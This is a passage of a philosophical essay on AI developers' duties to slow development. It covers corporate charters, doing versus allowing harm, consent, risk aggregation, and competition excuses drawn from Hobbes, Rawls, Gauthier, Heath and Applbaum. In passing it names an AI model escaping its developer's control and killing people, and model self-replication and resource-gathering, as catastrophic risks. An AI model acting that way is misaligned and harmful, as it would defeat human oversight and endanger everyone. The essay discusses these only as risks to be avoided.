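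A sudden halt to AI development could cause very large losses for third parties, including suppliers and savers who have nothing to do with it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts Anthropic's agreements for computing power at $475 billion over the next decade, and says the company cannot cancel most of them. It adds that AI stocks have accounted for nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 2026.

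These people's losses count fully, but Anthropic can't give them extra weight by treating them as its own costs. Suppose C had commitments of the same size and pacing made them all worthless. If A and B were already pacing, the loss would be about $740 for each expected death that C averted. In practice, developers should slow down in a way that gives suppliers and investors time to adjust, as long as the delay doesn't add much to the risk.

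### What the charters change

Directors of an AI company have fiduciary duties, which require them to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the company and its stockholders, and a director might say that the law therefore forbids her to sacrifice profit. American courts usually give directors a good deal of discretion over how to meet these duties, so even an ordinary company can often justify caution as good business. That is harder for a company that would clearly lose money by pacing its development.

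Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that gives directors more discretion. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's board may pursue the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside stockholders' financial interests. The form permits restraint but doesn't specify how much weight the board must give each of these aims.

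OpenAI's rules go further. When the company restructured in 2025, the Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) sought to keep investors' financial interests from diluting the company's safety mission. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General's office (2025), the operating company's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that a safety committee of the company's controlling nonprofit can also stop a new product's release.

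So OpenAI's directors cannot cite shareholders' profits as a reason to reject a safety measure. They might still avoid the rule by treating the pace of development as a commercial matter. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the newspaper that the nonprofit's control was illusory, because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If he is right, OpenAI is able to stop but may be unwilling to, and on Collins's account unwillingness is no excuse.

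Ordinary shareholders could not easily prevent Anthropic from slowing down either. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the share structure in the company's October 2026 prospectus gives public investors no say in how it is run. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the founders share a single vote worth 50.1 percent of the total on ordinary matters. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. This concentration of power is worrying in other ways, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that its investors won't let it slow down.

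### Limits that companies write for themselves

A charter can excuse a company from a duty only temporarily, because the company can amend it. Anthropic has already changed its own charter. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 certificate, which gave the company's purpose as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and notes that every later version up to 2024 used different wording. If a future charter required Anthropic to train a larger model every year, the board might be unable to lawfully stop that month's training run. It could still start amending the charter, and would have to do so if pacing was its duty.

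Outsiders can make a limit harder to remove. According to Not for Private Gain, a campaign that monitored the restructuring, OpenAI originally proposed a separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. The two attorneys general approved a different arrangement, under which the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI may therefore be unable to abandon its safety rules on its own, which would make it harder to race. A developer could claim that it was unable to pace its development only if a provision required it to race, and none of the provisions described here does.

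A company can also sign contracts that make it harder to slow down. According to reporting quoted by Zvi, Anthropic must pay some of its cloud providers "regardless of actual usage", so slowing down would cut its revenue without cutting those bills. Slowing down would be more expensive but still possible, since the company could use the spare computing power for safety research or for serving existing models. The company also chose to sign these contracts. A night watchman who takes a sleeping pill before his shift cannot guard the building while asleep, but he had a duty not to take the pill. Developers that expect to have to slow down have a similar reason not to sign contracts that would make doing so ruinous.

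The difficult case is an emergency that leaves no time for a vote or an amendment. If a company discovered that a training run had to stop within hours, and nobody had the authority to stop it, the company might be unable to act as a company. Collins thinks that when an organisation cannot do what is needed, the obligation may pass to people near it, including members acting outside their official roles. An engineer might then have to switch off the run without permission. Before starting a run, a company that can foresee such an emergency should give someone the power to stop it.

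## Why endangering people differs from failing to help them

The debate about how demanding moral duties can be developed around poverty relief. When Singer asked how much he ought to give to the refugees from East Bengal, he could assume that he had not driven them from their homes. A company whose own model might kill people would itself be causing the harm, so an excuse that is valid for a reluctant donor may not be valid for the company.

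Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, observes that nobody disputes our duties not to harm others. Duties to help are controversial, partly because they could take over our lives once we accept them. She writes in *“Negative” and “positive” duties* (2014) that a reasonable morality cannot continually require very large sacrifices of our own well-being. Duties not to harm seldom require such sacrifices, because most people can pursue their plans without seriously harming anyone.

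### Doing harm and allowing it

I do harm if I hold a child's head under water until she drowns, but I only allow harm if I see her drowning and walk past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several attempts to distinguish the two. On Philippa Foot's account, I do harm when I start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. I allow harm when I fail to stop the sequence, or when I remove an obstacle that would have stopped it.

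Some philosophers deny that the difference matters. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is about how much justification an act needs, and that unjustified acts of either kind may be equally bad. The police need less justification than my neighbour does to enter my home without permission, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as a neighbour's break-in.

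Quinn thought that harming people needs a stronger justification than failing to help them because their bodies belong to them. If others were allowed to injure us whenever they stood to gain more than we would lose, we would have no real say over our bodies. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that arbitrary rules could also give people a say, such as a rule that rights over the upper half of the body always come first. Fiona Woollard has tried to answer this objection by arguing that our bodies and belongings are really ours only if others may not harm them and we may sometimes refuse to use them for other people's benefit. On her view, ownership therefore supports both a strict duty not to harm and a limited duty to help.

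Many people's judgements follow this pattern. Suppose I will lose my job unless I dump chemicals that will make a family seriously ill. Nearly everyone would say I must refuse and lose the job. Now suppose a stranger is about to dump the chemicals, and I can stop him only by giving up my job. Far fewer people would say I must stop him.

Scheffler's rule lets me give my own losses extra weight whether I am harming people or failing to help them. Shelly Kagan objected in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) that such a rule would permit people to do harm for their own benefit. With a multiplier of 50, I could refuse to give up 1,000 units to bring strangers 10,000, but I could also inflict a loss of 10,000 on them to save myself 1,000. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to limit the multiplier to duties to help, or make it much smaller for harm. The founders of the three invented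 companies therefore have an even weaker case against pacing than they would under Scheffler's rule.

A duty not to harm can also become oppressive if interpreted too broadly. Almost everything we do has unforeseeable effects in the distant future, and some of them will be harmful. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should apparently do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh responds by asking whether an act increases anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance. A trip to the shops does not noticeably increase anyone's risk, but several of the people racing to build superintelligence say that their race does.

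### Which kind of duty developers have

An agent can kill without making death certain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a poisoner adds small doses to her victim's meals, and he dies although he had a 20 percent chance of surviving. Likewise, if a company trains a model that escapes its control and kills people, the company has started the sequence of events that killed them, not merely failed to rescue them, even if it thought that outcome unlikely.

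Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen that he would not otherwise have known how to make. The developer has removed an obstacle, which Foot would count as a way of allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat this as a separate category, enabling harm. They argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. A developer could therefore be required to sacrifice less to prevent misuse than to keep control of its own models.

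A machine also stands between the developer and the victims. Woollard argued in 2023 that how the distinction applies to machine designers depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet. But some cases are clear without new conventions. For example, someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park endangers the people there, even though the dog would cause any injuries.

A developer that does harm by building a dangerous model can't claim that it merely allowed the harm because a rival would have built the model anyway. Howard-Snyder imagines a Gestapo officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. Franz has still killed the prisoner, and Hans's availability doesn't make the killing any less wrong.

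Suppose that in Version A, company A paces while B and C race, so that the chance of catastrophe is 9 percent. If A covered C's $72 billion loss so that C could pace too, the chance would fall to 7 percent, at $450 per expected death averted. Pacing reduces the danger that A itself creates, while paying C would help protect people from a danger that C creates. Someone who thinks that only duties to help have a cost limit could consistently say that A must pace even at a ruinous cost, but must pay C only up to some limit. At $450 a life, A would probably not reach a reasonable limit unless it was running out of money.

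This distinction is less clear when a company has contributed to the danger its rival poses. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. Jason Hanna's discussion of such cases suggests that she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. A developer whose published methods helped a reckless rival move faster is in a slightly similar position. If it spends money on making that rival safer, it is partly limiting damage it helped cause, so it should not expect to be credited or excused as a charitable donor would be.

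A company might also propose to keep racing and pay to make a rival safer, as some airlines pay to plant trees. In her doctoral thesis, Unruh examines how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies when people offset risks this way. AI is a fairly favourable case for offsetting, because everybody faces the risk from both companies. If the payment lowered the total risk, no one would be in more danger than before. But the added danger from racing begins at once, while the benefit depends on what the rival does with the money. The company could also slow down, so the payment could hardly satisfy the people it endangers, any more than a driver who speeds through a village every day could satisfy the villagers by buying one of them new brakes.

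### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would say no. For a passenger who can expect to live another 40 years, a 1 percent risk of death means losing almost five months of life on average.

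Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences make Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Far more is at stake in Altman's decision, both good and bad. And unlike Altman, the driver at least asked his passengers.

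The stakes are less one-sided than he suggests, because the taxi example makes the benefit trivial. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, the family might tell the driver to make the jump.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper. No catastrophe followed, but that does not show that the release was safe enough, just as a successful jump would not show that the driver was right to try it. Häggström draws a similar lesson from the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". He finds the same tone in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the company wrote that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, and that the risks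 needed more research.

No one can reduce every risk to zero, so he asks where the limit should be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He does think some probabilities are too small to matter, and would not object to a chance of one in 10³⁰.

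The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction from AI that we would accept for its benefits. He put his own at 2 percent, reasoning that other dangers threaten us too and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but he judges the current risk to be well into double digits. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

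He warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carries an independent 2 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 18 percent after 10 releases, almost 50 percent after 34 and 87 percent after 100. To keep the total risk over 34 releases to 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent. Aaronson meant his figure to cover AI development as a whole, so this is a problem only for companies that might apply it to each release.

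The risks may not be independent. If the main danger is a flaw that every model shares, each uneventful release is some evidence that the flaw is not there. But later models are more capable, so the record of weaker ones may be weak evidence about them. Counting public releases can also miss some of the danger, because a company has to run a model internally before testing it.

The comparison with the taxi may imply that companies should do more than pace. Even when all three invented companies pace, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the same as the driver's chance of a crash. Pacing is much better than racing, but companies that pace still endanger everyone, and they would need a much better reason for doing so than saving five minutes.

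### Whether the public could consent

Consent matters more for endangering people than for failing to help them. A surgeon needs my permission to operate on me, but a stranger doesn't need it to refuse me money. Quinn accounts for this by holding that a negative right forbids others to harm me unless I wish it.

Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can apply to a technology that affects everybody. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto for each person should not be called informed consent, since some people would be unable to opt out. Häggström instead proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition held.

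Voters in the United States could not consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria, which is one reason to prefer approval by a majority of the world's population, as Häggström asks for elsewhere. Even a world majority might not be entitled to waive the rights of those who voted no. We do let majorities impose the risks of roads and power stations, which kill some people who opposed them, but those risks are far smaller and a public authority can regulate them. Three companies deciding among themselves have neither unanimous consent nor a public vote, so they cannot defend a 10 percent risk as one that people agreed to run.

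### Adding up small risks

The objection to a 10 percent risk of death does not depend on how many people face it. If Scanlon is right that each person must object on their own behalf, anyone with 40 years left to live can object that the risk takes four years of their life on average. That complaint is much stronger than any investor's complaint about $1,000.

If the risk of death is one in a million, the same person loses about 21 minutes of life on average. Suppose a company could remove a risk of that size by delaying a release for a month, and that the delay would cost each of its 4,000 employees a $1,000 bonus. Most people would rather lose 21 minutes than $1,000, so each employee has a stronger complaint against the delay than any member of the public has against releasing on time. If complaints can't be added together, the company may release the model on time. If they can, the company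 plainly ought to wait, because the delay averts 8,000 expected deaths at a cost of $500 each.

This comparison assumes that a complaint about a risk is weaker when the harm is less likely, as Frick (2015) maintains in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) describes Frick's main example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

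With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. The *ex post* approach judges by complaints about how things turn out, so it favours the first vaccine. Frick takes the *ex ante* approach, which judges each child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99. A doctor with only one patient would choose it. Frick thinks we should choose it for all one million children, because we could then tell each of them that we did what was in their best interest.

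Rüger replies with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring those hostages with flying glass and leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a theory that does not add up complaints implies that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, letting him kill one hostage gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, against 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25, so Frick's theory implies that you should let Zeta die. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether you know who is in the box.

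His objection has less force in the three-company example, because a catastrophe there kills everyone, not just a minority whose names we happen not to know. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) raises a more relevant worry by proposing that we discount complaints by objective chances instead of by our uncertainty. The inner workings of a finished model may already determine whether it will act against people. If so, a developer's estimate of 10 percent, or of one in a million, mostly reflects the developer's ignorance, and on Steuwer's view the developer could not use it to discount anyone's complaint.

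Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that the ex post approach does not give the public a strong complaint about small risks of catastrophe, even though it counts the people who actually die. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives on average, but it would lower each citizen's risk by only one in two million.

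Ex ante, then, each patient's claim is vastly stronger than any citizen's. Voorhoeve's compromise helps the citizens only if their claims are strong enough to count against the patients'. Curran tests whether they are by asking what people may refuse to do for one another. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. He ought to cross, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Since that risk would not justify letting the child die, Curran concludes that such risks do not count against a nearly certain death, however many people face them.

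An AI catastrophe would kill either all the citizens or none of them. Whatever Arthur does, almost certainly none will die, so he cannot tell the ten patients that he expects their deaths to save fifty other people. If the citizens' risks were instead independent, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it, so the ex post approach would favour the research.

Curran rejects the reply that Arthur should first compare the harms, which are deaths on both sides, and only then discount for probability. Curran imagines a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk from a falling plane. If we compared the islander's death with the travellers' convenience before discounting, we could never allow the flights, however small the risk.

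Curran's citizens want help, whereas the public in the bonus example objects to a danger that a company would create. The duty not to harm doesn't settle the matter without adding up complaints, because the airlines also create the danger to the islander, and most of us would let them fly. A person who refuses to add up complaints would have to let them fly even if there were eight billion islanders and a single crash would kill them all. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to let small complaints add up when each concerns a risk of death. Curran thinks that a plausible theory should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do so while refusing to let a man die to spare many passengers a delay.

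Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks the problem is general. She argues that many of the proposed alternatives to aggregation are themselves forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary conduct, because almost everything we do puts someone at some risk.

Opponents of aggregation can still object to a long series of small risks, because adding up the risks to one person is different from adding up the complaints of many people. Rawls's dental patient can sensibly count all her toothaches together. Likewise, I can object to the combined risk from every model the companies plan to release. If a company divided a 10 percent risk of my death into roughly 100,000 steps of one in a million each, I would still face the full 10 percent. People should therefore judge the companies' policy as a whole, and they need to add up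 complaints across the public only if the whole policy carries a very small risk.

### When everyone may also benefit

The companies could reply that each person also stands to gain. If Bostrom is right to compare superintelligence with risky surgery, a developer might use Frick's justification and tell each of us that it acted in our best interest.

We already let people endanger others for benefits of this kind. Ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians, but we allow them to speed because the risk is small and any of us might need one. That reasoning doesn't extend to larger risks. Frances Kamm imagines someone driving five people to hospital for anti-venom before a plague of deadly snakes arrives. The driver can get there in time only by running over a person blocking the road. Kamm thinks running the person over would be wrong, even to save five.

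Frick's justification also has to hold for each person, not just on average. On Bostrom's figures, racing in Version B gives everyone an expected 1,260 years. If pacing takes four more years, it gives a healthy 20-year-old about 1,380 expected years, but someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year only about 910, not counting the time spent waiting. Whichever option the developer chose, it could not honestly tell both people that the choice was in their interest.

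The sick person loses about 350 years from the delay and the 20-year-old loses about 120 from the race, so a rule that satisfies the strongest claim would favour racing. If the delay were one year, the sick person would lose only about 13 years and the rule would favour pacing.

But the sick person is asking for a rescue that the developers could provide sooner, while the 20-year-old is asking them not to put her life at risk. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, her complaint counts for more than a comparison of expected years suggests. Justifying a four-year delay would require her complaint to count for three times as much, and that needs further argument. The developers lack permission to impose this risk, and Bostrom's comparison with surgery doesn't provide it, because one patient's consent to a dangerous operation doesn't permit a surgeon to perform it on everyone else.

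## Whether competition weakens moral duties

A developer may accept that it has no right to endanger the public but still argue that competition changes what it must do. Suppose company B skips a safety test and releases its new model two months early. Company A has a similar model and would lose $2 billion in sales by running the test. The test would lower the chance that A's model causes a catastrophe by one in 100,000, preventing 80,000 expected deaths at a cost of $25,000 each. A skips the test too, and its chief executive argues that nobody can keep to rules that their rivals ignore.

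Few people would accept a restaurant's excuse that it stopped washing its knives because the one next door had. But philosophers have taken some versions of this excuse seriously. One version is that duties hold only within a moral community, and that competing companies do not form one.

### What a moral community is

A "moral community" can be a group whose members share standards, are entitled to hold one another to account, or care about one another's interests. Rival developers share some standards and can hold one another to account, but they care little about one another's interests.

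Competitors can share standards without liking each other, as boxers agree on what counts as a foul. Frontier developers share fewer standards than boxers do, though their public commitments to safety overlap. A collective obligation requires some agreement on standards, because companies can hardly carry out a plan together if they cannot identify it. It does not require agreement on moral theory, since a utilitarian and a Catholic can both see that they should lift a tree off an injured hiker.

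A company also can't escape a duty by rejecting the standard behind it. Rawls distinguishes obligations, which arise from voluntary acts such as promising, from natural duties, which apply whatever we have agreed to (*A Theory of Justice*, revised edition, 1999). The duty not to injure people is a natural duty, so we can't excuse injuring them by saying we never promised not to.

Rivalry does not remove a company's standing, which is its entitlement to demand that others do their duty and to complain if they don't. Rawls thinks that questions of justice arise where people have competing interests and feel entitled to press their rights on each other, and that saints who all worked for one agreed goal would have no disputes about justice. A company's own conduct is more likely to weaken its standing. A company that skipped a test is badly placed to criticise a rival for later skipping it too.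 But the people whom the rival's model endangers can also complain, and their standing is not weakened in this way. If a collective obligation needs somebody who is entitled to demand that the companies fulfil it, the public can make that demand.

Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, explains exactly what concern for one another involves. In what he calls a solidaristic association, each member must treat the others' successes and failures in some project much as they treat their own. If a brushfire threatens my neighbour's house, I should worry, help to save it and feel relieved when the fire is out. A has no such relationship with B, and nobody expects A's staff to be sad when B loses a customer.

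A collective obligation does not require this kind of concern. The two hikers may detest each other, as long as they care about the stranger. Rawls derives his principles of justice, including the natural duties, from a hypothetical agreement among people who take no interest in one another's interests.

### Duties to rivals and duties to the public

The lack of concern between companies does affect what they owe each other. A need not rescue B from a failed product, share a discovery that would help B catch up, or refrain from hiring B's best researchers. But A may not break into B's offices or sabotage its training runs. Hussain also holds that all human beings owe one another a minimal concern for survival and bodily safety. If we see a stranger running from an avalanche, we should be anxious for her and relieved if she escapes. B's employees are owed this concern too, and a catastrophe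 would kill them along with everyone else.

A owes the safety test to everyone its model endangers, not to B in particular. Rawls distinguishes obligations, which we normally owe to definite individuals such as the people we are cooperating with, from natural duties, which we owe to persons generally. If B stops paying A for a service, A may stop providing it, because B's breach can release A from what A owed B in return, but not from what A owes to other people. Similarly, a landlord whose tenant stops paying rent has a complaint against the tenant, but he has no right to let gas leak from the building into the street.

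A's chief executive therefore needs a reason why duties to outsiders are weaker, and the rivalry between A and B is not such a reason.

### Acting without assurance

A more promising argument is that nobody has to follow a rule without assurance, meaning good reason to believe that others will follow it too. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). His laws of nature tell people to seek peace, keep their agreements and treat each other as equals. People must always want these laws to take effect, because the laws always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*). But the laws do not always bind in action (*in foro externo*), because a man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin.

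A's situation is much less desperate. Losing $2 billion would not ruin a company whose founders are worth $20 billion each, and C may still be running its tests. Hobbes's excuse is also about self-preservation, since it spares people from disarming in front of those who would attack them. Running the safety test would not leave A defenceless against B, and skipping it mainly endangers people who are not attacking anyone.

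Hobbes thought that a common power strong enough to make everyone comply would solve the lack of assurance. Three companies in one country are already subject to such a power, and each can ask it to require the test by law. American and Chinese developers have no common government, so lack of assurance is a better excuse for them.

Even where Hobbes excuses people from acting on his laws, he requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to see them observed. A company that skipped the test and then lobbied against a law requiring it would breach even this lenient standard. Hobbes also says that people in a dispute must submit to an arbitrator, since nobody is a fit judge in his own cause. For developers, that would mean letting outsiders check their safety claims.

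Rawls says people stop cooperating either because they want the benefits without doing their share or because they are willing to do their share but suspect that others won't. This suspicion undermines disarmament agreements and can prolong hostility even among just people. He expects public institutions to remove the temptation to cheat and, with it, most of the suspicion. Where no such institution exists, he thinks people have a duty to help set one up, but only if doing so requires little sacrifice.

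Rawls requires people to help build just institutions only when this takes little sacrifice, and he puts a similar limit on the duty to help people in danger. He states no such limit for the duty not to injure people, and he finds it plausible that negative duties like this one carry more weight. On his view, A must therefore run its test even if the test is expensive and there is no regulator yet. It need not bankrupt itself campaigning for a testing law, but it should do what requires little sacrifice, such as publishing its test and giving evidence to legislators. Rawls is writing mainly about people, but he also wants the law of nations to make states respect natural duties, so he would probably not exempt companies.

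David Gauthier's theory is more useful to A. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) addresses a problem raised by the Foole, a character in *Leviathan*, who grants that it can be rational to make an agreement but asks why he should keep it when breaking it would benefit him. Gauthier compares a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever is best for himself, with a constrained maximiser, who is disposed to hold back for the sake of an outcome that is fair and benefits everyone involved. The constrained maximiser can expect to do better, because people will make agreements with him that they would not risk with a straightforward maximiser.

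Darwall sums up the resulting rule as keeping mutually beneficial agreements and otherwise maximising your own utility. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh says Gauthier thinks this restraint is rational only towards people with the same disposition. So if A and B had agreed to run the test and B broke the agreement, A would no longer have a reason to hold back for B's sake. If they had never agreed, A would never have had that reason.

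An act is probably not rational merely because it was useful to become the sort of person who would do it. Even if Gauthier is right that it is, his rule excuses A only in its dealings with B. A also has mutually beneficial arrangements with many members of the public, who buy its products, sell it electricity and elect the governments that regulate it. They would not have agreed to these arrangements if they had known that A would endanger their lives to save two months. The theory has more trouble explaining what A owes a farmer in Nigeria who has nothing that A wants. If all moral restraint depends on mutual advantage, A seems to owe her nothing, which is a good reason to doubt the theory.

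Gauthier's account of markets does not help A either. He describes the perfectly competitive market as a "morally free zone", and one of its conditions is that people are unconcerned about each other, which rival companies easily meet. But he also requires that there be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A risk of killing everyone is a very large externality, so a market that creates such a risk is not a morally free zone.

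### What competition is for

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath explains what competition permits. He argues that much of everyday morality exists to keep people out of collective action problems, but a competition is a collective action problem that society sets up on purpose. If every runner trains an extra hour a day, the most talented one still wins, and all of them have lost an hour. We still encourage them to train because the spectators benefit.

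Price competition works in a similar way. Two petrol stations would both earn more if neither cut its prices, but when they undercut each other, drivers pay less and other people can judge from the price how scarce petrol is. An owner who refused to cut her prices because she would not want her rival to undercut her would be misapplying the golden rule.

Heath therefore thinks competition exempts companies from some ordinary moral rules, but only for tactics that bring benefits of this kind. A may build a better model than B, charge less for it and bargain hard over the price of chips, without worrying about what happens to B. But A must not profit from a market failure, for example by exploiting its customers' ignorance or shifting its costs onto other people. Gauthier's *No Need for Morality* (1982), which Heath quotes, went further and argued that moral constraints would be harmful in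 a competitive market. Heath replies that real markets always contain externalities and people who know less than the seller.

His example of Hungarian paprika closely resembles the skipped test. In 1994, shortly after Hungary privatised its food production, an epidemic of lead poisoning broke out. Investigators found that paprika manufacturers had been adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to the spice to improve its colour. Honest producers were at a disadvantage, so the practice spread until a manufacturer could have said, almost truthfully, that everyone was doing it. Officials had to remove all the paprika in the country from the shops.

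Similarly, A has kept $2 billion in sales by leaving the public with a risk it could have removed, not by finding a cheaper way to make a safe model. Heath takes his rule for such cases from sport, where a good player does not start playing dirty just because her opponent has. He accepts that a company may lose by following this rule, sometimes severely. A company that cuts corners puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, as an athlete who takes steroids does, whereas a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations puts no such pressure on other surgeons.

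Heath thinks such pressure can provide an excuse, which may reduce the blame for an act, but never a justification, which would make the act right. If B's early release had brought A close to bankruptcy, A's executives might deserve less blame than B's, who went first, but A's executives still ought to have run the test. Heath also thinks companies should not oppose rules that would correct a market failure, as carmakers did when they lobbied against compulsory seat belts. A law requiring the test would remove the disadvantage that A complains about.

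Heath's view is weaker where it relies on economic efficiency. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing, so an efficient outcome can still leave some people very badly off. Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that even under perfect competition his approach does not rule out significant harms. They think that in real markets it requires too much of companies if the aim is to achieve efficiency, and too little if companies give up that aim. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, also denies that his approach applies in real conditions.

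Heath cites a theorem that makes the difficulty worse. If one market failure remains, correcting another may not make the market more efficient. Since B is already selling an untested model, the market as a whole may not work better if A tests. It is safer to base A's duty on the public's claim not to be endangered, and to use Heath's account only to explain why competition does not cancel that claim.

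The account is also harder to apply to racing in general than to one skipped test. Faster development could endanger outsiders, but it could also bring them cheaper software and earlier medical treatments. Heath calls competition healthy when its benefits to outsiders exceed the competitors' losses, but in the AI race outsiders would bear most of the losses too. Deciding whether the race is healthy therefore requires the same comparison of lives and years as deciding whether pacing is impartially best.

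### "If we don't, someone else will"

Lawyers, politicians and executives often claim that their roles permit them to harm people in ways that would otherwise be wrong. *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) examines this claim through the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who after the Revolution executed the king and then the members of each defeated faction in turn, with the same professional detachment.

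Applbaum presents the usual excuses in pairs. In each pair, the weaker claim may be true but justifies little, while the stronger one would justify a lot but is false. His own example is a campaign strategist who smears an opponent. Four of the pairs can be adapted to company A:

| Weaker claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|
| People expect AI companies to skip tests | People consent to it |
| The rules of the industry allow it | Fairness to the other competitors makes it morally permissible |
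| It does more good than harm | It leaves nobody worse off on balance and benefits some people |
| If A doesn't do it, someone else will | If A doesn't do it, someone else will do something worse |

People can expect to be mistreated without consenting to it. Applbaum observes, in a passage that Heath quotes, that a used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to deceive them about the car's defects. That expectation does not entitle the dealer to do it.

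Applbaum finds the argument from fair play the most promising, at least for some sharp practices. People who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme have to accept some of its burdens, which might include having tactics that the scheme allows used against them. A could use this argument to defend some rough treatment of B, since both chose to compete, but not to defend endangering the many people who never joined the scheme and whom A's model might kill.

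"Someone else will" is true in the sense that B's untested model is on the market whatever A does, but A's model adds a risk that only A can remove. Developers often make the stronger argument that if careful companies fall behind, reckless ones will lead. Applbaum thinks such claims are false in the practices he studies, but in Version B of the three-company example, the claim is true by assumption for a company whose rivals both race.

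A company in that position would have a real justification for racing, but only because racing made the public safer. The argument also has to hold for the particular act. Skipping one test, for example, might win A two months of sales without making B any more careful. A profits if people believe the argument, so by Hobbes's point about arbitrators, someone other than A should judge whether it is true.

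A's chief executive could also say that she is acting for the investors and has a duty to them. To test excuses of this kind, Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland, people cheat and poison one another for their own gain. In Roland, they do the same things, but each acts as someone else's trustee, so they all take pride in their virtue. The victims are no better off in Roland. Applbaum argues that a promise to wrong a third party has no moral force, and this is as true of a promise to investors as of a contract killer's promise to a client.

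A also cannot justify skipping the test by saying that the law permits it. A government might have good reasons to let developers set their own testing rules, for example because officials know too little to write better ones. In Applbaum's view, an act may be wrong to do even if it is not wrong to allow. Like Scanlon, he assumes that harm must be justifiable to each person who suffers it, and he admits that a straightforward consequentialist would have no deep objection to an adversarial practice whose benefits matched its burdens. A consequentialist would still object to A's decision, because A could have averted each expected death for $25,000.

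### Blaming the race

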